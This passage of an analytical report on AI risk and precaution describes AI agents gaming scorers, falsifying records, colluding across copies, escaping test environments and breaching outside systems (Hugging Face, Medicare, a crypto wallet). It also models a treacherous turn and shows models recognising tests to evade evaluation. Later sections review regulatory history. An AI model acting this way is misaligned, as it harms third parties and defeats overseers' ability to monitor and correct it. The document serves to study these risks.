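Publishing a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, is just as permanent. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They had told the United States government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

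PHP's developers could publish a patch along with the flaws, but replacing a cryptographic method can take decades. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, a common method for checking that nobody has altered a file, was weaker than intended. Others carried out a practical attack in 2017, and the US standards agency doesn't plan to finish retiring it until 2030. Replacing an encryption method also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, because they can read those messages if they later learn how to break the old encryption.

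Secrecy is easier to reverse than publication, but it protects people only until someone else finds the same weakness. Several teams found the PHP flaws within months of one another. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance each year of independently discovering a cryptographic weakness, and a replacement takes five years, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of finding it before the replacement is ready. The companies' restriction is therefore useful mainly if engineers start on a replacement immediately.

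Even starting to replace the method could give the secret away, because telling engineers to abandon a method suggests that something is wrong with it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a software flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. A cryptographic weakness may be much harder to rediscover from a hint, but as AI gets better at mathematics, people who keep such a weakness secret should expect to have less time to replace the method.

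## Would warning signs of losing control come in time?

Some people expect AI failures to grow gradually, so that weak systems misbehave clumsily, people catch them, and the lessons help to control stronger systems. Others expect the most dangerous systems to behave well until nobody can stop them. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, trace the second view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky, an early AI safety theorist, argued that there may be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" by a system that had only pretended to share human aims.

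Whether warning signs come in time depends heavily on how likely an AI system must be to succeed before it tries to escape human control. Suppose a system would gain 1 by escaping and lose 9 if people caught it trying. Trying would be worthwhile for the system only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent. As the system became more capable, that chance could rise gradually from 10 to 90 per cent without any attempts, and the first attempt would probably succeed. If the system would lose only 0.1 when caught, it would start trying once its chance passed about 9 per cent, and most of its early attempts would fail.

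Warnings therefore come from reckless systems rather than patient ones. Real systems may not calculate like this, but the chance of a warning still depends on whether they misbehave when they are likely to fail and how hard they try to hide it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises when they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

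Many of the exercises may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the exercises but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some cheating, and that cheating became more common as training went on.

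OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May, and around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later.

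Hugging Face itself caught the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI saw the first warning signs about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so the main problem was the response rather than detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

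OpenAI has since stopped training the model behind most of the attack and expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff who receive a severe alarm should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI revised the monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so this doesn't show how well it would catch something new.

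The agents did try to conceal their cheating. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small-scale falsified entries. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt, summarising the findings, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They behaved more like the reckless system in the example than the patient one.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot but doubts that later ones will be as clear. She thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on human investigators. Six months before the attack, the typical known case was a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. She argues that another jump of the same size might lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company.

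The investigation was narrow. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity and relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers noted where this mattered to their conclusions. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could not question the main model, and that their analysis mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

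### Incidents that took months to find

Other incidents took much longer to come to light. By 16 October OpenAI had published a list of 19, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical but still bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, which happened on 26 June and which OpenAI discovered in September, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

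The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

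Detection therefore took up to 54 days, OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell the agency, and the news took nine more to reach the prime minister's office. Even instant detection would have shortened the 92-day total only if OpenAI and the government had then acted promptly.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the delay probably did little damage. The prime minister still complained about the delay, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

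OpenAI also decides which incidents to publish. In September it released the first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Before that, it had not disclosed an incident in which agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum. OpenAI said this was because the case resembled others it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

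Independent lists have the same weakness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports, so METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

There are signs of improvement. OpenAI found and published the latest incident on its list, which happened on 6 October, within ten days.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, said their models had hacked real systems during testing. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

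Agents tried to insert malicious code into a software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, as Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The AI Security Institute detected the behaviour on 28 July and had made it public by 6 August. It says no harm resulted.

In October the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Researchers replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

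The replay counts against the most charitable explanation, that the model thought everything was part of an exercise. That explanation is more plausible for four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated. In those, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

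### How much is a good test result worth?

Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. OpenAI has since found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, according to the documentation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

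Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes training OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, after which the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions.

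For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the test. A dangerous one always passes if it recognises the test, and passes 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |

If dangerous models nearly always recognise the test, people learn almost nothing from a pass. A failure is still strong evidence of danger, because no safe model in the example fails.

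Monitoring helps because it covers what agents do in their ordinary work as well as in tests. OpenAI's reviews of past activity uncovered the Medicare breach and several other incidents. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million it had flagged. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, because a scan that caught only 70 per cent of such incidents would still have a 24 per cent chance of finding all four.

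Monitoring also depends on what models reveal in their written reasoning. Fortune reports that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. AI systems also do much of the checking, and they make mistakes. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had got them. In the incident of 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

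### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

People can learn from small failures only if the next system is close enough in capability for the lessons to still apply. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities do not make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If this holds, developers can prepare for systems somewhat stronger than today's, test whether their methods work, and leave the problems of much stronger systems until later.

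The assumption is compatible with very fast progress. If AI accelerates research, several steps could follow one another within months, so the forecasting errors that Todd found don't refute it. A sudden rise in one test score doesn't refute it either. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, improving its reliability on each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task from 12 to 82 per cent.

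A large jump in many abilities after a modest increase in computing power and research would show that the assumption was false. For instance, a new model might use 10 per cent more computing power than its predecessor but complete month-long projects instead of hour-long ones. None of the 2026 incidents required such a jump. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that is a much smaller jump and concerns one type of ability.

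But behaviour can change suddenly even if capabilities don't. In the example of the patient system, the chance of success rose smoothly, but the system made its first attempt only when that chance passed 90 per cent. A treacherous turn could therefore happen even if Google DeepMind's assumption is correct.

Correcting minor failures might even make a loss of control without warning more likely. When developers penalise the misbehaviour they detect, a model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave only when it won't get caught. In the example, raising the penalty for failure from 0.1 to 9 stops all the attempts that would probably have failed, which are the ones that give people a warning.

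A defender of the gradual view could reply that companies run thousands of copies of a model, and one careless copy could expose the others. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of giving a plan away, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one did. But copies of the same model tend to reason alike, so their chances are not independent. One agent did refuse to join the attack on Hugging Face because it considered the activity malicious, but a refusal warns people only if they see it in time.

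### Does preventing small accidents remove the warnings?

If people act only after seeing harm, preventing small accidents could make a catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred attribute this argument to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Unless serious accidents happen, the public is unlikely to support a ban on advanced AI research, and safety work makes such accidents rarer and milder. It might therefore be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

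Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely to get a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late for anyone to respond. If dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful enough to succeed, there may be no useful accidents at all.

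Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, explains that warnings can be absent even if no AI system is hiding anything. Before the financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from others, failures did not lead to stricter rules until the whole banking system had become fragile. AI could gradually weaken connected institutions in a similar way, so Vredenburgh recommends monitoring and stress tests. She also objects that a regulator who keeps rules weak in the hope of an accident treats the accident's victims as a mere means.

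Sterri and Skjelbred would instead use anger about job losses to build support for a ban. In the short run, this might mean opposing policies that slow automation or soften its effects. The strategy would let one AI harm grow in order to win precautions against another. They consider this less objectionable than relying on accidents, but admit that mass unemployment could increase misuse and strengthen authoritarian movements.

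The case for allowing accidents is weaker if people can learn from failures that hurt nobody. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, but OpenAI responded by delaying Astra's release and changing how it trains and monitors models, and several state attorneys general began asking questions. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These logs and reviews would preserve many of the warnings without anyone having to tolerate the harm.

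### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted on a warning in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

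In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alarm and let a test continue. This time the company found the problem in testing and held the model back before customers could use it. The decision left OpenAI free to release the model later if it could fix the faults.

The precaution caused only a fairly short delay, because a replacement was ready about a month after the planned release. OpenAI would face a much harder choice if every model it could build failed the tests while its competitors kept releasing theirs. The tests also revealed the problem only because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved during them.

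Judging one model at a time can miss a risk that builds up across releases. Vredenburgh points out that a precautionary rule may never apply if each release adds only a little risk, because no single release seems dangerous enough to stop.

### From minor failures to a decisive one

The 2026 incidents are good evidence that agents misbehave long before they can permanently escape human control. People found the failures, contained them and often identified a cause they could fix, such as impossible exercises or rewards for cheating. Someone who expects gradual failure would predict this pattern, and it makes trial and error a reasonable way to deal with minor failures.

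The incidents are much weaker evidence about a decisive failure, meaning one that people could not correct. No known agent has been in a position to take control permanently, so nobody has seen how one would behave if it expected to succeed. The known cases also leave out any agent that hid successfully, and such agents would be the most worrying.

Even if warnings come, people have to respond faster than they did in 2026. OpenAI failed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face in the six weeks after its staff first saw agents misbehaving, and Australia's prime minister learned of the Medicare breach after three months. Governments could shorten these delays by requiring companies to report serious incidents within days and to decide in advance which results will stop a test or a release. Faster reporting would not help against a system that waited to act until it was likely to succeed, so precautions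 against it would have to be in place before any warning, as with other risks of ruin.

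## What does the history of regulation show?

Governments have made serious mistakes both by waiting and by taking precautions. They waited too long on tobacco and asbestos but acted in time to limit the damage from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and at least one government probably gave up too much to avoid nuclear accidents. The three features used to compare AI harms explain much of the difference between these cases.

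| Case | Reversibility | Observability | Feedback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Smokers who quit young avoid most of the harm | Poor at first, because lung cancer has other causes | Decades |
| CFCs | The ozone layer needs most of a century to recover | Good once scientists measured ozone over Antarctica | Decades |
| Recombinant DNA | Unknown in 1974, since an escaped organism might have spread | Good in laboratory tests | Months to years |
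| Nuclear power | Poor after a major accident | Good for accidents, poor for small doses of radiation | Hours for an accident, decades for cancers |
| Commercial aviation | Deaths are permanent, but airlines can ground and repair aircraft | Very good | Days to months |

### Tobacco and asbestos

Smoking usually takes decades to cause lung cancer, so millions of people already smoked by the time scientists could measure the danger. British and American researchers published strong evidence in 1950, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found that the death rate was 52 per cent higher among smokers. One tobacco executive said that "doubt is our product", and according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, tobacco companies paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty even though their own research confirmed the danger.

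The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, cigarette companies had to print a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A bill in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones, but the companies fought it, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state ones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled lawsuits with state governments for $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

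The harm to people was far larger. The Surgeon General later estimated that smoking killed 20 million Americans prematurely between 1964 and 2014. If stronger warnings had prevented only 5 per cent of those deaths, they would have saved a million lives.

Governments were even slower to act on asbestos. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that the dust was harming workers, but Britain did not regulate it until 1931 or ban all asbestos until 1999. Asbestos cancers still kill more than 2,000 people a year in Britain. A Dutch estimate suggests that the Netherlands could have saved 34,000 lives by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. In 1965, a link with one of these cancers was plausible but unproven.

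For much of this time, governments had strong evidence and so no longer faced an evidence dilemma, but they still acted slowly. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes a 2001 collection of such cases, which suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Anyone who recommends waiting for evidence about AI therefore also needs a reason to expect governments to act on it.

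The tobacco case also shows how a company can lengthen feedback time by keeping its research to itself. The California report describes similar behaviour by oil companies. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but recommends that they publish their safety practices and let outsiders check their claims. This would help with any harm that a company can see before the public does, such as the agent incidents that OpenAI took months to disclose.

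### Acting on CFCs before the science was complete

CFCs are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had offset the reduction.

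In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Scientists still disagreed about the cause in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Within about six months, measurements from aircraft had convinced most scientists that CFCs were responsible. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate CFCs.

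Waiting for this confirmation would have delayed the treaty by only a few months, so its timing is a weaker example of precaution than people often suppose. The 13 years between the first warning and the treaty mattered much more. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, and scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. If governments wait until they see this kind of damage, it will last for decades even if they then respond well.

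The treaty also let governments start with a modest precaution. It required them to review the science at least every four years, and they could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty.

Acting on CFCs was unusually easy because only a few companies made them and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Only a few companies also build the most capable AI models, but none of them has a substitute that offers the same benefits without the risk of losing control.

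### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of American biology, issued guidelines on this basis in 1976.

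Government scientists then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and exposing mice to them. The mice almost never became infected. The NIH began to loosen the guidelines in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) reports that scientists had by then carried out thousands of experiments without any known harm to health.

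The precaution made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a British military laboratory because it couldn't find one secure enough at home. But American regulators approved insulin from bacteria in 1982, so the guidelines can't have delayed it by more than a few years.

Nobody knew in 1974 what the tests would find, so the good safety record doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake. The pause was short and easy to reverse, and scientists could study the danger without releasing anything. Under the earlier model of learning, it is better to wait for the test in these conditions.

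The moratorium was also easier to agree on than a pause in AI would be. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and they depended on public funds. AI companies compete with one another and would lose far more money by stopping.

### What did precaution against nuclear power and modified crops cost?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Morone and Woodhouse report that the accident exposed people living within fifty miles, on average, to less than 1 per cent of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. American utilities nevertheless ordered no new reactors for about three decades. The risk analyst John Graham blames precaution for this and argues that it left the country heavily dependent on fossil fuels.

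Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), reply that orders had collapsed before the accident, mainly for economic reasons. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of the 191 reactors they were building or planning, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner add that reactors produce dangerous waste. The economic evidence is a good reply to the claim that fear alone stopped construction, but stricter safety rules may also have made later reactors more expensive.

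Germany is a better test because its government chose to close reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimate that closing more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, which increased because power companies burned more coal.

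Supporters of Germany's reactor closures can point to the cost of an accident, but the closures still seem to have been an expensive mistake. They replaced a rare and visible harm with a common one that people hardly notice. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion. By 2011 the world had seen two accidents of this severity in roughly 15,000 reactor-years, which suggests a risk of about 0.13 per cent a year for ten reactors. At that risk, the closures would be worthwhile only if an accident cost more than €2 trillion, over ten times as much as Fukushima. This calculation leaves out nuclear waste.

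The harm from restricting genetically modified crops is harder to determine. *Science Versus Presumption in Assessing Risk* (2011), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, treats these crops as the leading example of excessive precaution. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that delays in approving Golden Rice, a modified variety that contains a source of vitamin A, had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. Critics reply that the rice wasn't ready, since early versions produced lower yields than local varieties.

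On the other side, the Nature Institute, which is critical of genetic engineering, quotes a European Environment Agency warning against repeating the weak risk assessments that failed to identify the harm from asbestos. The warning is a reason to test genetically engineered crops thoroughly, but it includes no estimate of how much harm they might do. Without one, nobody can say whether avoiding that harm would justify giving up a useful crop.

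### Trial and error in aviation

Flying has become much safer as engineers have learned from crashes. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of 39, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders. They look for the cause and leave blame to the courts. Pilots can report near misses confidentially, so airlines learn from errors that hurt nobody. A crash may kill hundreds of people, but regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type during the investigation.

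These advantages don't help if people put aircraft back into service too soon. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner model, broke up over the Mediterranean. Its operator grounded the fleet and modified the planes, but resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. A second Comet broke up in April. Engineers then put a complete fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, which showed that it had weakened with use.

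American regulators made a similar mistake in 2018, after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. They estimated that the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the fault, but they let the planes keep flying while it worked on a fix. Five months later, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. OpenAI followed the same pattern when it resumed testing in July 2026, days before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

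Aviation also depends on precaution. A manufacturer must show regulators that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, so trial and error mostly corrects faults that earlier tests missed. The California report cites building codes as another example of rules developed through trial and error. A collapsed building is also easy to see, and engineers can study it before they approve the next one.

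### Wildavsky's argument for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that trial and error usually makes a society safer than trying to prevent every error. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, call prevention a strategy of anticipation, which requires people to know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. The alternative, resilience, means recovering from harm and learning from it. It requires less foresight but depends on plenty of wealth, knowledge and organisation that people can apply to any problem.

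*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) explains Wildavsky's reasoning. Like Sunstein, Wildavsky thought that precaution has hidden downsides, because people who forbid an activity until they are sure it is safe lose benefits they would have discovered only by trying it. He also held that a system as a whole stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, if a government rescues every failing company, the economy adapts less well to new dangers.

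The link between wealth and health, which Sunstein raised in the arsenic example, is important to the argument. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a middle-aged factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. If AI made most people that much richer, slowing it down could lead to many deaths.

Wildavsky accepted exceptions. According to Short, he preferred anticipation when people can both predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If only one of these is true, he still favoured resilience. A decade earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described another exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. If a small error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

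These exceptions conflict when applied to a loss of control over AI. People can't predict it well, which favours resilience, but they couldn't recover from it, which favours anticipation. Anticipation should take priority, because resilience depends on people still being able to respond. Wildavsky's argument is much stronger for ordinary software faults, or for job losses that governments are willing and able to compensate.

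Short objects that Wildavsky gives trial and error too much credit. Wildavsky inferred from people living longer that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers, but people also live longer because governments monitor public health and act on what they find. Short adds that a society can become safer on average while some people are harmed by other people's experiments. With AI, the people who lose their careers may not be the ones who gain from cheaper services.

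Morone and Woodhouse offer another explanation of the same good record. They studied how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, and threats to the ozone layer and the climate, and asked why none of these had caused a catastrophe there. They found that regulators often limited the possible damage in advance, made cautious assumptions when they were uncertain, and tested for dangers instead of waiting for accidents. If this is right, the record supports a mixture of anticipation and resilience. But the record covers only one country up to 1988, and luck may also have helped.

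### Collingridge's dilemma

Wildavsky's approach assumes that people can still correct a technology after they discover what is wrong with it. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that this is often untrue. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows which changes it needs. By the time people know, change has become slow and expensive. For example, engineers could easily have changed the design of cars in 1908, but nobody could have predicted how much cars would pollute the air.

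Controlling a technology late is hard partly because people come to depend on it, as they did on light-water reactors. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that people who benefit from a technology also resist attempts to restrict it. The tobacco industry is one example.

The California report applies similar reasoning to the internet. The internet's designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another, although researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program that was apparently meant to count the computers on the internet, and within a day it had spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of them. By the time companies and the public were using the internet, its basic design was very difficult to replace. Better early choices would probably have made later hacking harder, though they would not have prevented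 all of it.

Late control sometimes works, however. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, when tens of millions of cars were already on American roads. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and the California report cites an estimate that they have saved over 8,900 lives a year. Governments could require belts late because cars carry people just as well with them, and could remove CFCs late because substitutes also kept food cold. Filters can similarly be added late to an AI model because they block few ordinary requests.

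Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies and policies that people can easily correct, instead of trying to predict every effect. His reasoning is close to that behind quasi-option value but doesn't require probabilities. His remedy would also make Wildavsky's approach work better, because trial and error is only useful if people can act on what they learn.

### How common are false alarms?

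Hansen and Tickner looked in the literature and in interviews for cases of governments regulating harmless things, which critics often say precaution leads them to do. They found 88 cases that someone had described as false alarms, but confirmed only four. They counted a case as confirmed only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence that the risk didn't exist.

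| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

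The other three confirmed cases are food irradiation, a crop disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The expected pandemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease. The rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 among the roughly 40 million people vaccinated by then, which implies 200 to 400 cases.

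Acting on a false alarm can still be a good decision. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar pandemic, spending $135 million would have been worthwhile at any probability above about 2 per cent. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, which would have avoided most of the harm. Officials rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long. In 1957, a large outbreak was under way when only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients.

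Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticises an earlier version of the review for counting many uncertain risks as real. For example, that version treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as causes. Some of the review's other verdicts seem to understate real risks. It lists mad cow disease as unsettled, although the human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

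The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If none of these risks turned out to exist, and governments had regulated them all, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. The definition of a false alarm leaves out excessive regulation of real but small risks, which is many critics' main worry. Sunstein's example of arsenic in drinking water would not count as a false alarm, because arsenic is poisonous.

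Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can quickly correct a false alarm. This was true of swine flu, but American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for almost twenty years after concerns arose in the late 1960s. Hansen and Tickner's review is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of proven false alarms. It doesn't show how often precautions are mistaken, because it examined cases that critics had called false alarms, not a representative sample of precautions.

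### Why remembered cases can mislead

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection has the opposite bias, since it contains only warnings that proved correct. The agency asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones. It tried to fill the gap by including Hansen and Tickner's review in its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

Suppose that scientists issue 100 warnings and 20 prove correct. Precaution would look right every time in a book about those 20 and wrong every time in a book about the other 80. If each precaution causes a loss of 1 and ignoring a correct warning causes a loss of 10, acting on all 100 warnings causes a loss of 100 and ignoring them all causes a loss of 200. If only five warnings were correct, ignoring them all would cause a loss of 50, half the loss from acting on them all. Collections of famous cases don't show which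 of these situations governments are in.

The random sample of 100 risks in the study by Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the regulation was justified. We also can't assume that past regulators applied a sound standard. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European laws and court decisions in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (2017). They found that legislators did not consistently follow the European Commission's guidelines on precaution, although judges came closer.

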